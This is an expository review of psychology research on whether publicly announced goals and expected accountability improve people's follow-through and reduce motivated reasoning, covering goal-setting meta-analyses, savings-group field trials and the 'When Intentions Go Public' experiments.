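# Public commitment and scrutiny: do announced goals and expected questioning improve follow-through and reduce bias?

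## What are public commitment and accountability, and how could they change what people think and do?

An analyst tells her colleagues that she will finish a report by June and then explain its conclusions to them. She has made a public commitment by naming the date. A public commitment is a goal, plan or position that a person has stated to others, who can later compare it with what the person does. She has also taken on accountability by agreeing to explain her conclusions. Accountability is the expectation that one may have to explain or justify one's judgements or actions to someone else. Dieters, managers, legislators and scientists enter similar arrangements, sometimes by choice and sometimes because an employer or a journal requires it. Psychologists have run experiments on these arrangements since at least the 1960s.

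Her colleagues might hope that the report arrives in June, and that its conclusions are less biased than they would have been if nobody had planned to ask about them. The first hope is about follow-through, which means doing what one said one would do or intended to do. Either hope can easily be met without the other. She could deliver a report on time that defends whatever she already believed in March, or she could take every objection so seriously that she is still rewriting in September.

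Both terms cover a wide range of arrangements, which makes the research harder to combine than it looks. *A Test of a Model for Commitment* (Kiesler and Sakumura, 1966) defines commitment as the binding of a person to acts. The definition doesn't mention an audience, so a promise made in private would count. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a chapter by Tetlock and Mellers about intelligence agencies, breaks accountability into questions about who must answer to whom, for what, under which ground rules and with what consequences. An analyst may or may not know her colleagues' views. They may be collaborative or adversarial, and they may care about how she reached her conclusions or only about whether she turns out to be right. Laboratory arrangements are usually much simpler. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger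 (1989) told some participants that they would have to justify their political opinions to another participant in a recorded conversation, and told others that nobody could trace their answers. An "effect of accountability" in an experiment like this is the difference between expecting one such conversation, with no boss or career involved, and being completely anonymous.

### Wanting to be right and wanting a particular answer

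Of the many causes of biased conclusions, scrutiny should most obviously help with motivated reasoning, which means handling evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants to reach. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990) set out the version of the idea that most researchers still use. She separated accuracy goals, where a person wants the correct conclusion whatever it may be, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular conclusion.

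Kunda argues that accuracy goals and directional goals both affect reasoning through the beliefs and methods people use. Someone with an accuracy goal puts in more effort, attends more carefully to the relevant information and chooses the methods that seem most appropriate, while someone with a directional goal chooses the methods that seem most likely to produce the desired answer. But people with directional goals still try to construct a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they adopt the desired conclusion only if they can find enough support for it. In Kunda's example, people who want to believe that they will succeed academically may recall more of their past successes than their failures, and invent a theory about why their personality suits them to study. They feel objective because they do not notice that a different wish would have led them to recall different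 memories.

Suppose the analyst proposed the programme her report evaluates. She wants to know whether it worked, and she also wants it to have worked. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, argue that people can hold both goals strongly at once, though they acknowledge a rival view that the stronger one goal is, the weaker the other. If they are right, making the analyst care more about accuracy would not by itself weaken her desire for the programme to have worked.

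Kunda listed expecting to have to justify a judgement as one of the conditions that create accuracy goals, and she thought there was strong evidence that such goals produce more careful thinking. She also pointed out that participants in those experiments had no reason to prefer one answer to another. The analyst does have a preference, which seriously limits how far the evidence applies to her. The theory seems to allow for two outcomes in her case. If she is already building a justification for an imagined neutral observer, a real questioner might expose its weak points early enough for her to change her mind, or might just push her to search harder for support.

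Greater care does not correct every bias. Kunda noted that incentives and instructions to be accurate had failed to remove several, including hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that one would have predicted it. Extra effort helps only if a person knows a better method, recognises it as better and can recall it. For example, an analyst who does not know how to correct for a small sample will not learn how just by expecting questions about it.

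Motivated reasoning is also hard to identify. In the 1970s, critics argued that researchers could explain every supposed demonstration of it without assuming a motive. If earlier evidence gave an analyst good reason to expect success, she may read an ambiguous result as favourable only because success seems more plausible to her. So a slanted conclusion doesn't prove that she wanted it, and an experiment that reduces the slant has not necessarily reduced motivated reasoning.

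### The gap between intending and doing

Finishing by June raises a different problem, since the analyst may sincerely intend to finish and still not do it. In *Beyond the cross-section*, Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues (2026) cite an analysis in which 46% of the people who intended to be physically active failed to follow through. Sheeran and Webb (2016) report in *The Intention–Behavior Gap* that the mismatch between intention and action comes mainly from people who intend to act and do not, rather than from people who act without having intended to.

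Correlations make intentions look more powerful than this. Sheeran and Webb report an average correlation of 0.53 between intentions and later behaviour across 422 studies, which counts as large in psychology. Intentions can therefore statistically account for about 28% of the differences in behaviour (0.53 squared). Even that share may not be causal, because a person who already runs every week will both intend to run and go running. A better test is to change the intentions of a randomly chosen group and see whether their behaviour changes too.

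In an earlier review, *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, the same two psychologists, Webb and Sheeran (2006), found 47 experiments that randomly assigned participants and significantly strengthened intentions relative to a control condition. On average, intentions changed by d = 0.66 and behaviour by d = 0.36.

The statistic d is a standardised difference between two groups:

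d = (average of the treated group − average of the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individuals spread around their average. If weekly exercise has a standard deviation of 100 minutes, d = 0.36 means the treated group exercised for 36 minutes more per week on average. If scores follow a bell curve, the average treated person would do better than about 64% of the comparison group at d = 0.36 and about 75% at d = 0.66, compared with 50% if the treatment had no effect. Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, use the conventional labels of small for 0.2, medium for 0.5 and large for 0.8. A small effect on whether patients take a vital medicine could matter far more than a large effect on a questionnaire, so the labels don't measure importance. Some papers instead report g, which is d corrected for small samples,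 and readers can interpret it the same way.

When intentions changed, behaviour changed too, but by only a little over half as much in standardised terms. Even this probably overstates the effect of intentions, because Conner and Norman describe 15 further experiments in the 2006 review where the treatment barely affected intentions (d = 0.07) and behaviour still changed by 0.20. Some treatments must have changed behaviour in another way, perhaps by making people more confident that they could do it. The 0.66 change in intentions is also an average over treatments that had succeeded in changing them. Another review that Conner and Norman cite found an average change of only 0.34 across 70 interventions designed to change intentions.

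Later reviews also found that behaviour changed less than intentions. In 11 experiments on physical activity, a change of 0.45 in intentions accompanied a change of only 0.15 in behaviour. In 25 experiments on physical activity or healthy eating, the figures were 0.64 and 0.41. This suggests that strengthening the analyst's resolve would help somewhat, but that a good deal would still depend on what happens between March and June.

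### What an audience might add

Colleagues give a person a reputation to lose. Tetlock and his coauthors describe accountability as a way of enforcing rules and norms, in which people who cannot give an acceptable account of their conduct face some censure. Reputation also affects whether people commit themselves in the first place. *Observability Increases the Demand for Commitment Devices* (Exley and Naecker, 2017) reports a field experiment in which participants could agree to forfeit money if they failed to carry out an action. More of them agreed when the choice was public than when it was private. This is good evidence that people commit partly to impress others, but not that they then follow through.

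A second proposed cause is the wish to be consistent. Isenberg and Brauer (2022) trace it to people's desire to maintain both their self-image and an acceptable public image, so it could have some effect even when nobody is watching. People also have a practical reason to appear consistent. In an experiment reported in *Consistency as a Signal of Skills*, Falk and Zimmermann (2017) found that consistency goes together with skill, so other people value it, and this leads people to act consistently.

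Colleagues can also help simply by reminding and checking. Sheeran and Webb cite an experiment in which 8% of young, healthy participants forgot to carry out an intended action after a five-second delay, and 24% forgot when they had to divide their attention. People also tend to avoid checking their own progress, apparently because they would rather keep a favourable view of how they are doing. A colleague who asks in April how the draft is going helps with both problems. An automatic calendar alert might provide much of the same benefit without putting anyone's reputation at stake.

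The last candidate, preparing for objections, concerns the quality of the conclusions more than the deadline. If the analyst expects questions, she may look for weaknesses in her argument before anyone else does. Tetlock and colleagues call this pre-emptive self-criticism. They also describe two less admirable ways of coping: moving towards the audience's known opinion and defending a position already taken.

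Sheeran and Webb note that an audience may do harm when an intention is tied to the kind of person someone wants to be. If other people notice the intention, their recognition may leave that person feeling less need to act.

The wish for consistency is the most awkward of these causes, because it helps people follow through but can also keep them from changing their minds. Kiesler and Sakumura paid people different amounts to perform an act that fitted their existing beliefs, then gave all of them a strong message arguing the other way. Those who had been paid more resisted the message less. The researchers suggested that a larger payment leaves a person less committed to the act. If so, the more committed participants were harder to sway with a contrary argument. The same resistance could help the analyst when she is tempted to put the report off for another month, but it could also lead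 her to dismiss new data that contradict her in May.

A lot therefore depends on what she announced. Promising to finish the work by June leaves her free to report whatever she finds, but promising to show by June that the programme succeeded also commits her to a conclusion. Revising that conclusion would mean breaking her word in front of the people whose good opinion she wants. At worst, the result is escalation of commitment, where a person puts more resources into a failing course of action because she chose it.

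### Uncertainty, moderators and random assignment

An audience usually brings several of these causes at once, so working out which ones matter requires careful comparisons, and every comparison carries some uncertainty. Researchers commonly express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value about 95 times in 100 if they repeated the study many times. If an experiment finds d = 0.36 with 100 people in each group, the interval runs from roughly 0.08 to 0.64, so the true effect could plausibly be close to nothing or fairly substantial. With 25 people in each group, it would run from about −0.20 to 0.92. That range includes zero, so researchers could not rule out that there is no effect, but they would not have shown that there is none. With 1,000 people in each group, the interval would narrow to between 0.27 and 0.45.

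A narrow interval around an average still leaves much uncertainty about any one person. Jekauc and colleagues stress that a relationship across a group need not hold within an individual over time. Someone may exercise out of habit in a week when her intention is weak, and skip it in a week when her intention is strong. In one study they cite, more than 75% of the variation in daily physical activity was within people rather than between them.

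Averages can also hide differences between situations, so researchers look for moderators, the factors that an effect's size depends on. Conner and Norman list several from the 2006 meta-analysis. Changing intentions had larger effects on behaviour when the follow-up lasted 11.5 weeks or less and when participants had more control over the behaviour. The effects were smaller when conditions favoured habit.

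Findings like these are weaker than they look. Each experiment assigned people to the treatment at random, so its two groups should differ in little else, but nobody randomly assigned the experiments themselves to have short or long follow-ups. If the short ones happened to deal mostly with single acts, such as attending a medical appointment, and the long ones mostly with diets, the apparent effect of time might really be an effect of the type of behaviour. Testing many moderators also makes false findings more likely. Conner and Norman mention a review covering 144 possible moderators of the link between intending to exercise and exercising. If none of them made any difference, and researchers tested each one once at the usual 5% threshold, about seven would still appear to matter.

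The same caution applies to audiences. If experiments where people reported their progress to a group found larger effects than experiments where people kept private records, the audience might not explain the difference. The group experiments might also have provided more coaching or recruited keener volunteers. Keener volunteers are a real possibility because people readily make commitments in order to be seen making them. Stronger evidence would come from a single experiment that gave all volunteers the same goal and coaching, then randomly assigned them to report to a group or keep a private record.

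## Do people follow through more when others know their goal or check their progress?

Few experiments have randomly assigned whether people have an audience. Most of the evidence comes from meta-analyses, which pool many studies and compare those that had an audience with those that didn't. In two large meta-analyses, the studies with an audience had better results. The experiments that randomly assigned an audience had more mixed results. In one of them, having a friend follow the person's progress seemed to add little to a weekly text message.

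### Goals that other people know about

Epton, Currie and Armitage (2017), in *Unique Effects of Goal Setting on Behavior Change*, pooled 384 comparisons from 141 papers, covering 16,523 people. Each comparison came from an experiment that gave a goal to randomly chosen participants and otherwise treated everyone the same. About two-thirds of the comparison groups were told only to do their best. On average, having a goal improved behaviour or performance by d = 0.34 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.41).

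The evidence about publicity comes from 255 of these comparisons. The goal was public in 58 of them, known only to the person delivering the intervention in 108, and completely private in 89. The effect of goal setting was larger when the goal was public than when it wasn't, by an average of 0.41 (95% interval 0.20 to 0.61). If the 255 comparisons had about the same average effect as the whole review, the effect would be roughly 0.25 when the goal wasn't public and 0.66 when it was. A difference of that size would be well worth having if publicity caused it.

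Publicity may not have caused the difference, because nobody randomly assigned the 58 comparisons to have public goals. Goal setting also worked better when a group shared the goal (by 0.48) and when the study took place in a workplace (by 0.44), and it worked less well with university students (by 0.25). A goal that a work team shares is almost certainly public, so the same few experiments could account for several of these results. This overlap is a serious problem because Epton and colleagues tested each factor separately, so their analysis can't show whether publicity would still matter among studies with similar settings and goals. They ran more than 50 of these tests, but chance is an unlikely explanation for the publicity result, which would turn up less than once in a thousand tries if publicity made no difference.

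The review also applies poorly to someone like the analyst with her June deadline. In about three-quarters of the comparisons, somebody else chose the goal, so most participants had not promised anything. An experimenter announcing a participant's target to an audience isn't quite the same as a person telling her colleagues what she intends to do. Two-thirds of the comparisons involved university students, about half concerned mental tasks such as completing a maze, and the average follow-up lasted about two weeks.

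Two experiments in the review included both public and private goals, which allows a comparison within the same study, and neither found a larger effect for public goals. In a sports experiment by Smith and Lee (1992), the effect size relative to having no goal was 0.80 for private goals and 0.77 for public ones. McCaul and Kopp (1982) studied an environmental behaviour and found effects of 0.56 for women and 0.57 for men when the goal was private, but only 0.11 and 0.30 when it was public. Both experiments were very small. With 17 people in each of Smith and Lee's goal groups, the true difference between public and private goals could easily be more than half a standard deviation in either direction. McCaul and Kopp's public goals also came with a witnessed contract, so publicity wasn't the only difference. These results are too weak to overturn the larger pattern, but they don't support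 it.

A contract witnessed by someone else is about as explicit as a public commitment can get, but combining a goal with such a contract changed behaviour by only 0.11 (interval −0.09 to 0.30) across 21 comparisons with 791 people. This seems odd, given how helpful public goals looked elsewhere in the review. There may be too few contract studies, as Epton and colleagues suggest, or public goals may owe some of their advantage to the teams and workplaces where researchers set them. A review by Coupe and colleagues (2019) was a little more positive about weight loss. According to McMaster Optimal Aging's *Written commitments, such as behavioural contracts, may increase weight loss*, it found that written commitments may help overweight adults lose weight in the short term when added to other support for changing habits.

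### Progress that other people see

Colleagues who know about a deadline may not know how the work is going. Harkin, Webb and colleagues (2016), in *Does Monitoring Goal Progress Promote Goal Attainment?*, collected 138 randomised studies, with 19,951 people, of interventions that prompted participants to check their own progress. Most of the studies concerned health, and had participants weigh themselves, wear pedometers, test their blood sugar or keep food diaries. The interventions greatly increased how often people checked their progress (d = 1.98) and improved goal attainment (d = 0.40, interval 0.32 to 0.48).

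For 112 of the studies, the researchers could also say who saw the results of the checking:

| Who saw the results | Studies | People | Effect on goal attainment (95% interval) | Effect on how often people checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Others present at the time, as in a weight-loss class | 3 | 214 | 0.55 (−0.16 to 1.26) | 2.47 |
| Nobody at the time, but participants reported them later | 95 | 12,155 | 0.47 (0.37 to 0.58) | 2.51 |
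| Only the participant | 14 | 3,177 | 0.19 (0.05 to 0.33) | 1.09 |

Harkin and colleagues conclude that monitoring works better when people report the results or make them public. The evidence for fully public monitoring is very weak, because it comes from only three studies and the interval includes zero. The evidence that reporting to someone works better than reporting to nobody is much stronger. The effect was 0.47 with reporting and 0.19 without it, and the two intervals don't overlap. Reporting could mean just submitting a step count or a diary of asthma symptoms, which is much less public than sharing the results with friends.

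Reporting could work simply by making people check their progress. In the studies with reporting, the interventions raised the frequency of checking by about 2.5 standard deviations, compared with 1.1 in the studies without it. A woman who has to send her step count to a nurse every Friday must first look at her pedometer. If more frequent checking explains the better results, an app that repeatedly reminded her to enter a number might work as well as reporting to the nurse.

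The nurse may also use the number to help the patient. Many participants were managing high blood pressure, diabetes or asthma, and a clinic that receives worrying readings can change the treatment or call with advice. Feedback was associated with better results. The average effect was 0.68 in the six studies that gave immediate feedback on behaviour and 0.35 in the studies that gave none. The comparison between reported and unreported monitoring is across different studies, as is the one between public and private goals. Harkin and colleagues ask for experiments that compare reported and unreported monitoring directly.

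Harkin and colleagues describe an experiment that shows how hard it can be to separate the effect of checking your own progress from the effect of being seen. Polivy and colleagues (1986) asked female dieters to taste some chocolates and to eat as many as they needed to judge them accurately. Some of the women had to leave their wrappers on the table, and others had to drop them into a wastebasket already half full of wrappers. The women who left them on the table ate fewer. Harkin and colleagues think this was because the wrappers helped the women keep count. But anyone who walked in could also have counted the wrappers, and the women may have cared about that.

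The true effects are probably smaller than the headline figures. Researchers are more likely to publish a small study when it has a striking result, and the pattern of results in this review suggests that some small studies with weak results are missing. A standard correction, which estimates the missing studies and adds them back, cuts the overall effect from 0.40 to 0.19. Harkin and colleagues argue that the correction goes too far when results vary as much as these do, and they found an effect of 0.33 in the 70 studies with at least 35 people per group. A value between 0.2 and 0.35 seems reasonable. A bias large enough to halve the average could also distort the difference in effect between reported and unreported monitoring.

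In the goal-setting review, setting a goal had a much larger effect, by 0.60, in 22 comparisons where somebody else monitored the participants without giving them feedback. The researchers also monitored the comparison groups, so being watched cannot explain the improvement on its own. A goal may give people a standard that they know an observer could hold them to. The two reviews have different findings on whether the other person needs to be physically there. Goals set online or on a computer had smaller effects than goals set face to face, by 0.46, but monitoring programmes with no face-to-face contact did at least as well as those delivered in person (0.54 and 0.35). Meeting someone may help when a person takes on a goal and matter less once they are reporting progress, although differences between the studies might also explain this.

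### When researchers randomly assign the audience

*An Empirical Examination of the Antecedents of Commitment to Difficult Goals* (Hollenbeck, Williams and Klein, 1989) reports one of the earlier direct tests, which varied whether 190 college students' grade goals were public or private. Students were more committed to difficult goals when the goals were public. But commitment here means how determined people feel to reach a goal, and people who feel determined may still not do the work. In some other experiments, people did less to act on an intention after someone had noticed it.

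Munson and colleagues (2015) gave pedometers to 165 people with obesity and tracked their walking for 12 weeks, according to *Committing to exercise*, the University of Michigan's own account of the trial. Each week, participants could use a website to commit to a walking goal for the week ahead. One group's commitments and results stayed private. The system automatically posted the second group's commitments to Facebook, and posted both commitments and results for the third. The two public groups also chose supporters who received these updates by email. According to the trial's registration on MedPath, a post gave the number of days on which the participant expected to reach a step target.

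Publicity discouraged some people from making commitments. Participants in the private group made a commitment in 88% of weeks, compared with 78% when the system announced the commitment and 77% when it also announced the result. Over 12 weeks, participants in the public groups went, on average, a little more than one extra week without a commitment. Announcing the result made almost no further difference, which suggests that people disliked announcing a goal more than they feared having a failure announced. This is surprising, since missing a goal in public seems more embarrassing than stating one, but perhaps participants assumed that their friends would ask about the result anyway.

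On average, all groups walked more than before, with increases ranging from 957 steps a day in the private group to 1,407 in the group with public goals and results. The differences between groups were not statistically significant. If the groups were about equal in size, each had about 55 people, and the confidence interval for a difference between two groups would extend about 0.37 standard deviations either way. The trial therefore could not rule out a moderate benefit from publicity or a small harm. The best single estimate is that making goals and results public added 450 steps a day, which would be worthwhile if real.

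Even a clear benefit would have been hard to credit to the announcement alone, because the posts also asked for support. Friends replied with encouragement and offered to walk together, look after children or lend a dog. Someone whose neighbour takes the children for an hour may walk further because she has the time. Munson thought that friends knew better how to respond to a request than to a post that only gave numbers. If he is right, an announcement that asked for nothing might have done less.

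The missing commitments can also make the share of commitments kept a misleading measure of success. Suppose that 90 out of 100 people commit in private and 54 of them succeed, or 60%. With an audience, the 20 least confident people decide not to commit, including 4 who would have succeeded. Now 50 of the remaining 70 succeed, or 71%. The audience seems to have helped, although fewer people reached the goal. Counting the steps of everyone in each group, including people who made no commitment that week, avoids this mistake. People could also protect themselves by choosing easier commitments, which would inflate the success rate in the same way. The researchers planned to examine whether announcements have this effect, according to the registration details on Veeva.

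The deterrent effect seems to conflict with *Observability Increases the Demand for Commitment Devices*, where more people agreed to put money at risk when the choice was public. The difference may come from what the audience could see. In the walking trial, the system posted commitments, so a participant who made none could go unnoticed for a week. If other people can see the choice itself, refusing looks bad and accepting looks admirable before anyone has to follow through. This is only a guess from two experiments, but it would mean that an employer would get more pledges by asking for them in a meeting than by publishing whatever pledges people send in.

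Publicity can also attract the people most likely to succeed anyway. DeBar (2011) examined a school programme to prevent diabetes in which some pupils volunteered to promote it to other pupils or to appear in student media. Among pupils who were overweight or obese at the start, 44.6% of the volunteers were obese at the end, compared with 53.2% of the control group. Pupils in the programme who hadn't volunteered had about the same obesity rate as the control group (26.4% and 26.6%, counting pupils of every starting weight). Promoting the programme may have helped the volunteers stick to it. But pupils who volunteer to promote healthy eating in front of their classmates probably differ in motivation from those who don't, so the volunteers' lower obesity rate is weak evidence of what would happen if a school required every pupil to do the same.

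### Savings groups, text messages and village monitors

Saving is convenient to study because bank balances can be checked without relying on anyone's memory. In *Saving more in groups*, Kast, Meier and Pomeranz (2018) studied 2,687 low-income entrepreneurs in Chile, such as street vendors, who already met in groups of about 10 to 20 to repay small loans. Everyone was offered a savings account and randomly assigned to one of three conditions. The first group's basic account paid 0.3% interest after inflation. The second group was offered the same account and could also announce a savings goal to their loan group, which checked progress at its weekly meetings and gave recognition to those who met their goals. The third group's account paid 5%, and they made no announcements.

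People in the savings-group condition made 3.7 times as many deposits as people with the basic account, and their average balance was almost twice as high. The researchers estimate that taking up the offer added 25,900 pesos to total deposits, about 52 US dollars or 32% of an average month's income per person. This is a large effect on an important behaviour, and the comparison was randomised. But the groups combined a goal, an announcement, a weekly check and some praise, so the comparison can't separate their effects. People with the basic account also attended loan meetings, so the effect can't have come just from meeting other people.

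A year later, Kast and colleagues tried to find out which of these features mattered. They recruited 871 people who had opened an account in the original experiment, owned a mobile phone and wanted text messages to help them save. Some received a weekly message about their progress and had a "savings buddy", a real person whom the researchers also kept informed. Others received a weekly message about their own progress and how many other participants were succeeding. A control group received no messages. All three groups set goals in the same way, and none had meetings, stickers or rewards.

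The messages raised savings about as much as the original groups had, and the buddy made no detectable difference. Kast and colleagues suggest that regular feedback and follow-up may matter more than peer pressure. That seems the most natural reading, but the experiment doesn't quite prove it. Participants without a buddy learned how other savers were doing, which might have spurred them to save more. If so, the buddy could have had a real effect of about the same size. A cleaner test would have included a group that received messages only about their own progress. The participants had also asked for help by text message, so they may have been unusually responsive to it.

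Saving more wasn't necessarily good for these people, either. An audience that helps people keep to a goal will also help them keep to an unwise one. The savers' loans cost them about 90% a year, and many would have been better off repaying debt than saving at 0.3%. A small reserve might still be worthwhile for an unexpected visit to the doctor, and Kast and colleagues don't settle whether saving was the better choice.

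In India, the choice of observer did seem to matter. In *Social Networks, Reputation, and Commitment*, Breza and Chandrasekhar (2019) helped about 1,300 people in 60 villages in rural Karnataka review their finances, set a six-month savings goal and open a bank or post office account. They then randomly chose some savers in each village to have a monitor, another villager who received an update on the saver's balance every two weeks. The researchers assigned monitors at random in 30 villages, and savers in the other 30 chose their own from a list. Savers without a monitor had also set a goal and opened an account, so the experiment comes much closer than the Chilean groups to isolating the observer's effect.

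In the villages with random assignment, having a monitor raised total savings by 36%. The increase was across all the places people kept money, so savers weren't just moving cash from home into the bank. They worked more and cut unnecessary spending. The increase was still there 15 months after the experiment ended, when savers with monitors also reported fewer emergencies they could not pay for.

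Breza and Chandrasekhar wanted to know whether savers were trying to protect their reputations. If so, a saver should care most about impressing a monitor whose opinion will reach many people, or will reach the people she deals with every day. The researchers used detailed data on who visits, lends to, advises and prays with whom to calculate how central each monitor was, which depends on how many contacts a household has and how well connected those contacts are. They measured the monitor's closeness to the saver as one divided by the number of links between them, so a direct contact scores 1 and a contact of a contact scores 1/2. Savers saved 14% more when their monitor was one standard deviation more central, and 16% more when their monitor was one standard deviation closer.

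The gossip fits this explanation. About 63% of monitors told other people about the saver's progress, and 40% of savers heard gossip about themselves. Fifteen months after the experiment ended, the researchers asked randomly chosen villagers how good the savers were at reaching their own goals. The answers depended partly on how central the saver's monitor had been, which suggests that information about the savers had spread and that people remembered it.

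This is some of the best evidence that an audience can affect follow-through because people care about its opinion. Random assignment should make savers with central monitors similar to savers with peripheral ones, but the monitors themselves probably differ in more than their connections. Central monitors might be richer, more persuasive or better at giving financial advice. A close neighbour also has more chances to mention the savings goal in passing, which would remind the saver of it as well as put their reputation at stake. Breza and Chandrasekhar caution that reputation may not be the only explanation.

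The results from Chile and India may differ partly because the Chilean study compared having a buddy with getting a weekly message, whereas the Indian study compared having a monitor with having none. A text message alone might therefore have produced some of the 36% increase in India. The Indian monitors may also have had more influence because a villager's reputation affects whom she can borrow from and who will help her. A buddy who keeps quiet about a missed deposit is much less of a threat. Neither experiment covers people who would refuse to be watched. Breza and Chandrasekhar point out that people who most fear unwanted demands from others are probably the least likely to join a savings scheme that reveals their balance, and they cite an experiment in which some women accepted less income so that they could hide it from their relatives.

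Research on status is consistent with the Indian results. *When goals are known* (2020) describes four studies, with different samples and methods, in which people were more committed to a goal when they thought their audience had higher status than they did. They also performed better, apparently because they worried more about how the audience would judge them. Telling her manager about the June deadline would probably help the analyst more than telling an intern. But worry about being judged might also make her less willing to give her manager a date at all.

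### Separating the audience from reminders, help and money

The higher interest rate in Chile tested a financial incentive without an audience. The rate rose from 0.3% to 5%, but most participants did not respond, and balances rose only among the very largest savers. The estimate of the average effect is imprecise, so this result does not show that money doesn't work. The extra interest was also a small reward, less than three dollars a year on a balance of 50 dollars. That is a very different incentive from the risk of losing 50 dollars of one's own money for missing a target.

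To find out what money adds to an audience, or an audience to money, researchers need four randomly assigned groups: neither, an audience only, a stake only, and both. The effect of the audience without money is

average result with an audience only − average result with neither

and its effect when money is at stake is

average result with both − average result with a stake only.

If an audience improves follow-through less among people who already have a stake than among people who don't, the stake may already produce some of the effect an audience would. An experiment that compares people given both an audience and a stake with people given neither cannot show this, however many people take part.

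A similar design could separate the effect of being observed from the effects of reminders and help. Everyone would receive the same automatic message each week, so that reminders alone could not explain any effect of an audience. Some participants would have no observer, some would have one who sees their progress but agrees not to contact them, and others would have one who can also encourage them and offer practical help. A difference between the first two groups would be good evidence that being seen matters in itself. Everyone should also set a goal before learning whether anyone else will hear about it. Otherwise people who dislike publicity will choose easier goals or none, as some of the walkers may have done. Measuring that reluctance requires a separate experiment in which people know about the audience before they decide whether to commit.

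Researchers would also have to stop news from spreading between the groups. In the 30 Indian villages where savers chose their own monitors, people without a monitor saved as much as those who had one, and both groups saved about as much as the monitored savers elsewhere. Breza and Chandrasekhar found some signs that people in these villages talked about savings more often, and the unmonitored savers may well have overheard. A researcher who compared only these two groups would have concluded that monitors made no difference. Colleagues in an office also talk to each other, so a trial of announced deadlines would probably need to assign whole offices either to announce their deadlines or to keep them private.

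## Can announcing a goal reduce the effort put into it?

Some experiments have found that people do less to carry out an intention after someone else has noticed it. The best known are four experiments with German students in *When Intentions Go Public* (Gollwitzer, Sheeran and colleagues, 2009), and much of the popular advice to keep goals secret is based on them. Public goals help on average, and these results conflict with that less than they appear to, because the experiments involved an unusual kind of goal and an audience that took little further interest in it.

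### How recognition could replace work

The explanation comes from self-completion theory, which the psychologists Robert Wicklund and Peter Gollwitzer set out in 1982. It concerns identity goals, such as becoming a lawyer, a scientist or a good parent. These goals have no definite end, so people judge their progress by signs that they have the identity, which the theory calls symbols. A scientist's symbols might include giving lectures, advising students, owning the right equipment or just describing herself as someone who makes discoveries. If she lacks a symbol or fails at something relevant, she feels incomplete and looks for another symbol, of almost any kind. A scientist whose paper has been rejected may feel better after advising a student, although the paper is no closer to publication.

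Symbols work better when other people notice them. Byrka, Sciara and colleagues (2026), in *Does Committing to Green Goals Always Lead to Impactful Action?*, add that the audience doesn't have to approve. This part of the theory grew out of experiments in the 1920s and 1930s by collaborators of the psychologist Kurt Lewin. They found that a substitute task could make people feel they had reached a broader aim, provided someone had watched them do it. For example, a student who sets out to solve addition problems may come to see the aim as showing mathematical skill, in which case subtraction problems would serve just as well.

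Gollwitzer and his coauthors proposed that stating an intention could have the same effect. Suppose a law student says that she will read law journals regularly, and someone takes note. She now feels a little more like a lawyer, so she has less need to do the reading to get that feeling. This should happen only to people strongly committed to the identity, since nobody else feels incomplete without it.

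The theory also implies that everyday experience is a poor guide here, because people who feel incomplete look harder for an audience. Byrka and colleagues describe an experiment in which medical students who had been made to feel they were falling short posted more medical photographs on Instagram than other medical students. If your friends who post about marathon training rarely run a marathon, they may be posting because the training is going badly. Finding out whether the posts do any harm requires randomly assigning who posts.

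### The four experiments

In the first experiment, 49 psychology students wrote down their two most important study intentions for the coming week, such as studying more statistics. The experimenter read some students' intentions, supposedly to check that they had understood the instructions. The other students were told that the page was in the questionnaire by mistake and would be thrown away. A week later, all the students filled in a second questionnaire, marking the days when they had acted on each intention.

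The second experiment measured behaviour directly. The researchers selected 32 law students who were highly committed to a legal career and asked how strongly they intended to make the best possible use of educational opportunities in law. The experimenter either looked at the student's answer and asked whether they had meant to circle that number, or had the student drop the anonymous questionnaire into a box. She then gave the student what seemed to be a separate task, which was to try to solve up to 20 criminal law cases to help her choose material for a study package. Students had 45 minutes, plus time to finish the case they were on, and could stop earlier.

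The third experiment tested whether the effect depends on wanting the identity. About half of its 63 psychology students hoped to become clinical psychologists. All the students rated their intention to watch videotapes of therapy sessions, and the experimenter either studied the answer and tore off the page or handed back the whole questionnaire unread. A second experimenter then asked them to count moments of eye contact in a therapy video and let them stop whenever they liked. The researchers also divided the aspiring clinical psychologists by strength of commitment, based on whether they would change universities to get the best training.

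| Experiment and group | People analysed | Measure | Average if noticed | Average if ignored | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: psychology students | 49 | Days acted on each intention | 1.92 | 2.70 | 0.60 |
| 2: committed law students | 30 | Minutes on law cases | 41.5 | 45.7 | 1.10 |
| 3: all aspiring clinical psychologists | 29 | Minutes on the video | 29.5 | 34.2 | 0.68 |
| 3: those strongly committed | about 12 | Minutes on the video | 28.0 | 39.2 | 2.96 |
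| 3: those weakly committed | about 17 | Minutes on the video | 30.7 | 30.9 | 0.04 |

In every group where the theory predicts an effect, students did less when the experimenter had noticed their intention. Among the psychology students who wanted other careers, whether the experimenter had noticed made almost no difference.

The fourth experiment measured feelings instead of effort. Each of 24 law students wrote down three career intentions in the company of two people who posed as fellow students but worked for the researchers. Half the participants then told the group their intentions and heard the other two do the same, while the other half rated pictures of landscapes. Everyone then marked a line to show how much they felt like a jurist at that moment, guided by five pictures of a German Supreme Court judge that grew from small to large. Students who had shared their intentions placed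 themselves nearer the large judge, averaging 4.19 against 3.10 for those who had not. The scale seems to measure something real, since students who had studied law longer also scored higher.

### How much the experiments can show

All four results fit the theory, but only 168 people took part. The 95% confidence interval for the first experiment runs from about 0.03 to 1.17, so the harm could be anywhere from trivial to very large. In the third, the overall result for aspiring clinical psychologists is significant only in a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would give a p-value of about 0.08, above the usual 0.05 threshold. The most striking result, a difference of more than 11 minutes, comes from about a dozen people. That is an effect of nearly three standard deviations, which is implausibly large for a glance at a questionnaire.

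In a blog post co-written for Beeminder, Soule treats the split between strong and weak commitment as a sign of p-hacking (trying different analyses until one gives a significant result). Beeminder sells goal tracking, so it has an interest in the answer. The theory predicted this split, which counts against the accusation. But the paper calls the split by willingness to change universities an additional analysis and mentions no plan written beforehand, so readers can't tell whether the researchers would have reported a different measure of commitment if this one hadn't given a significant result.

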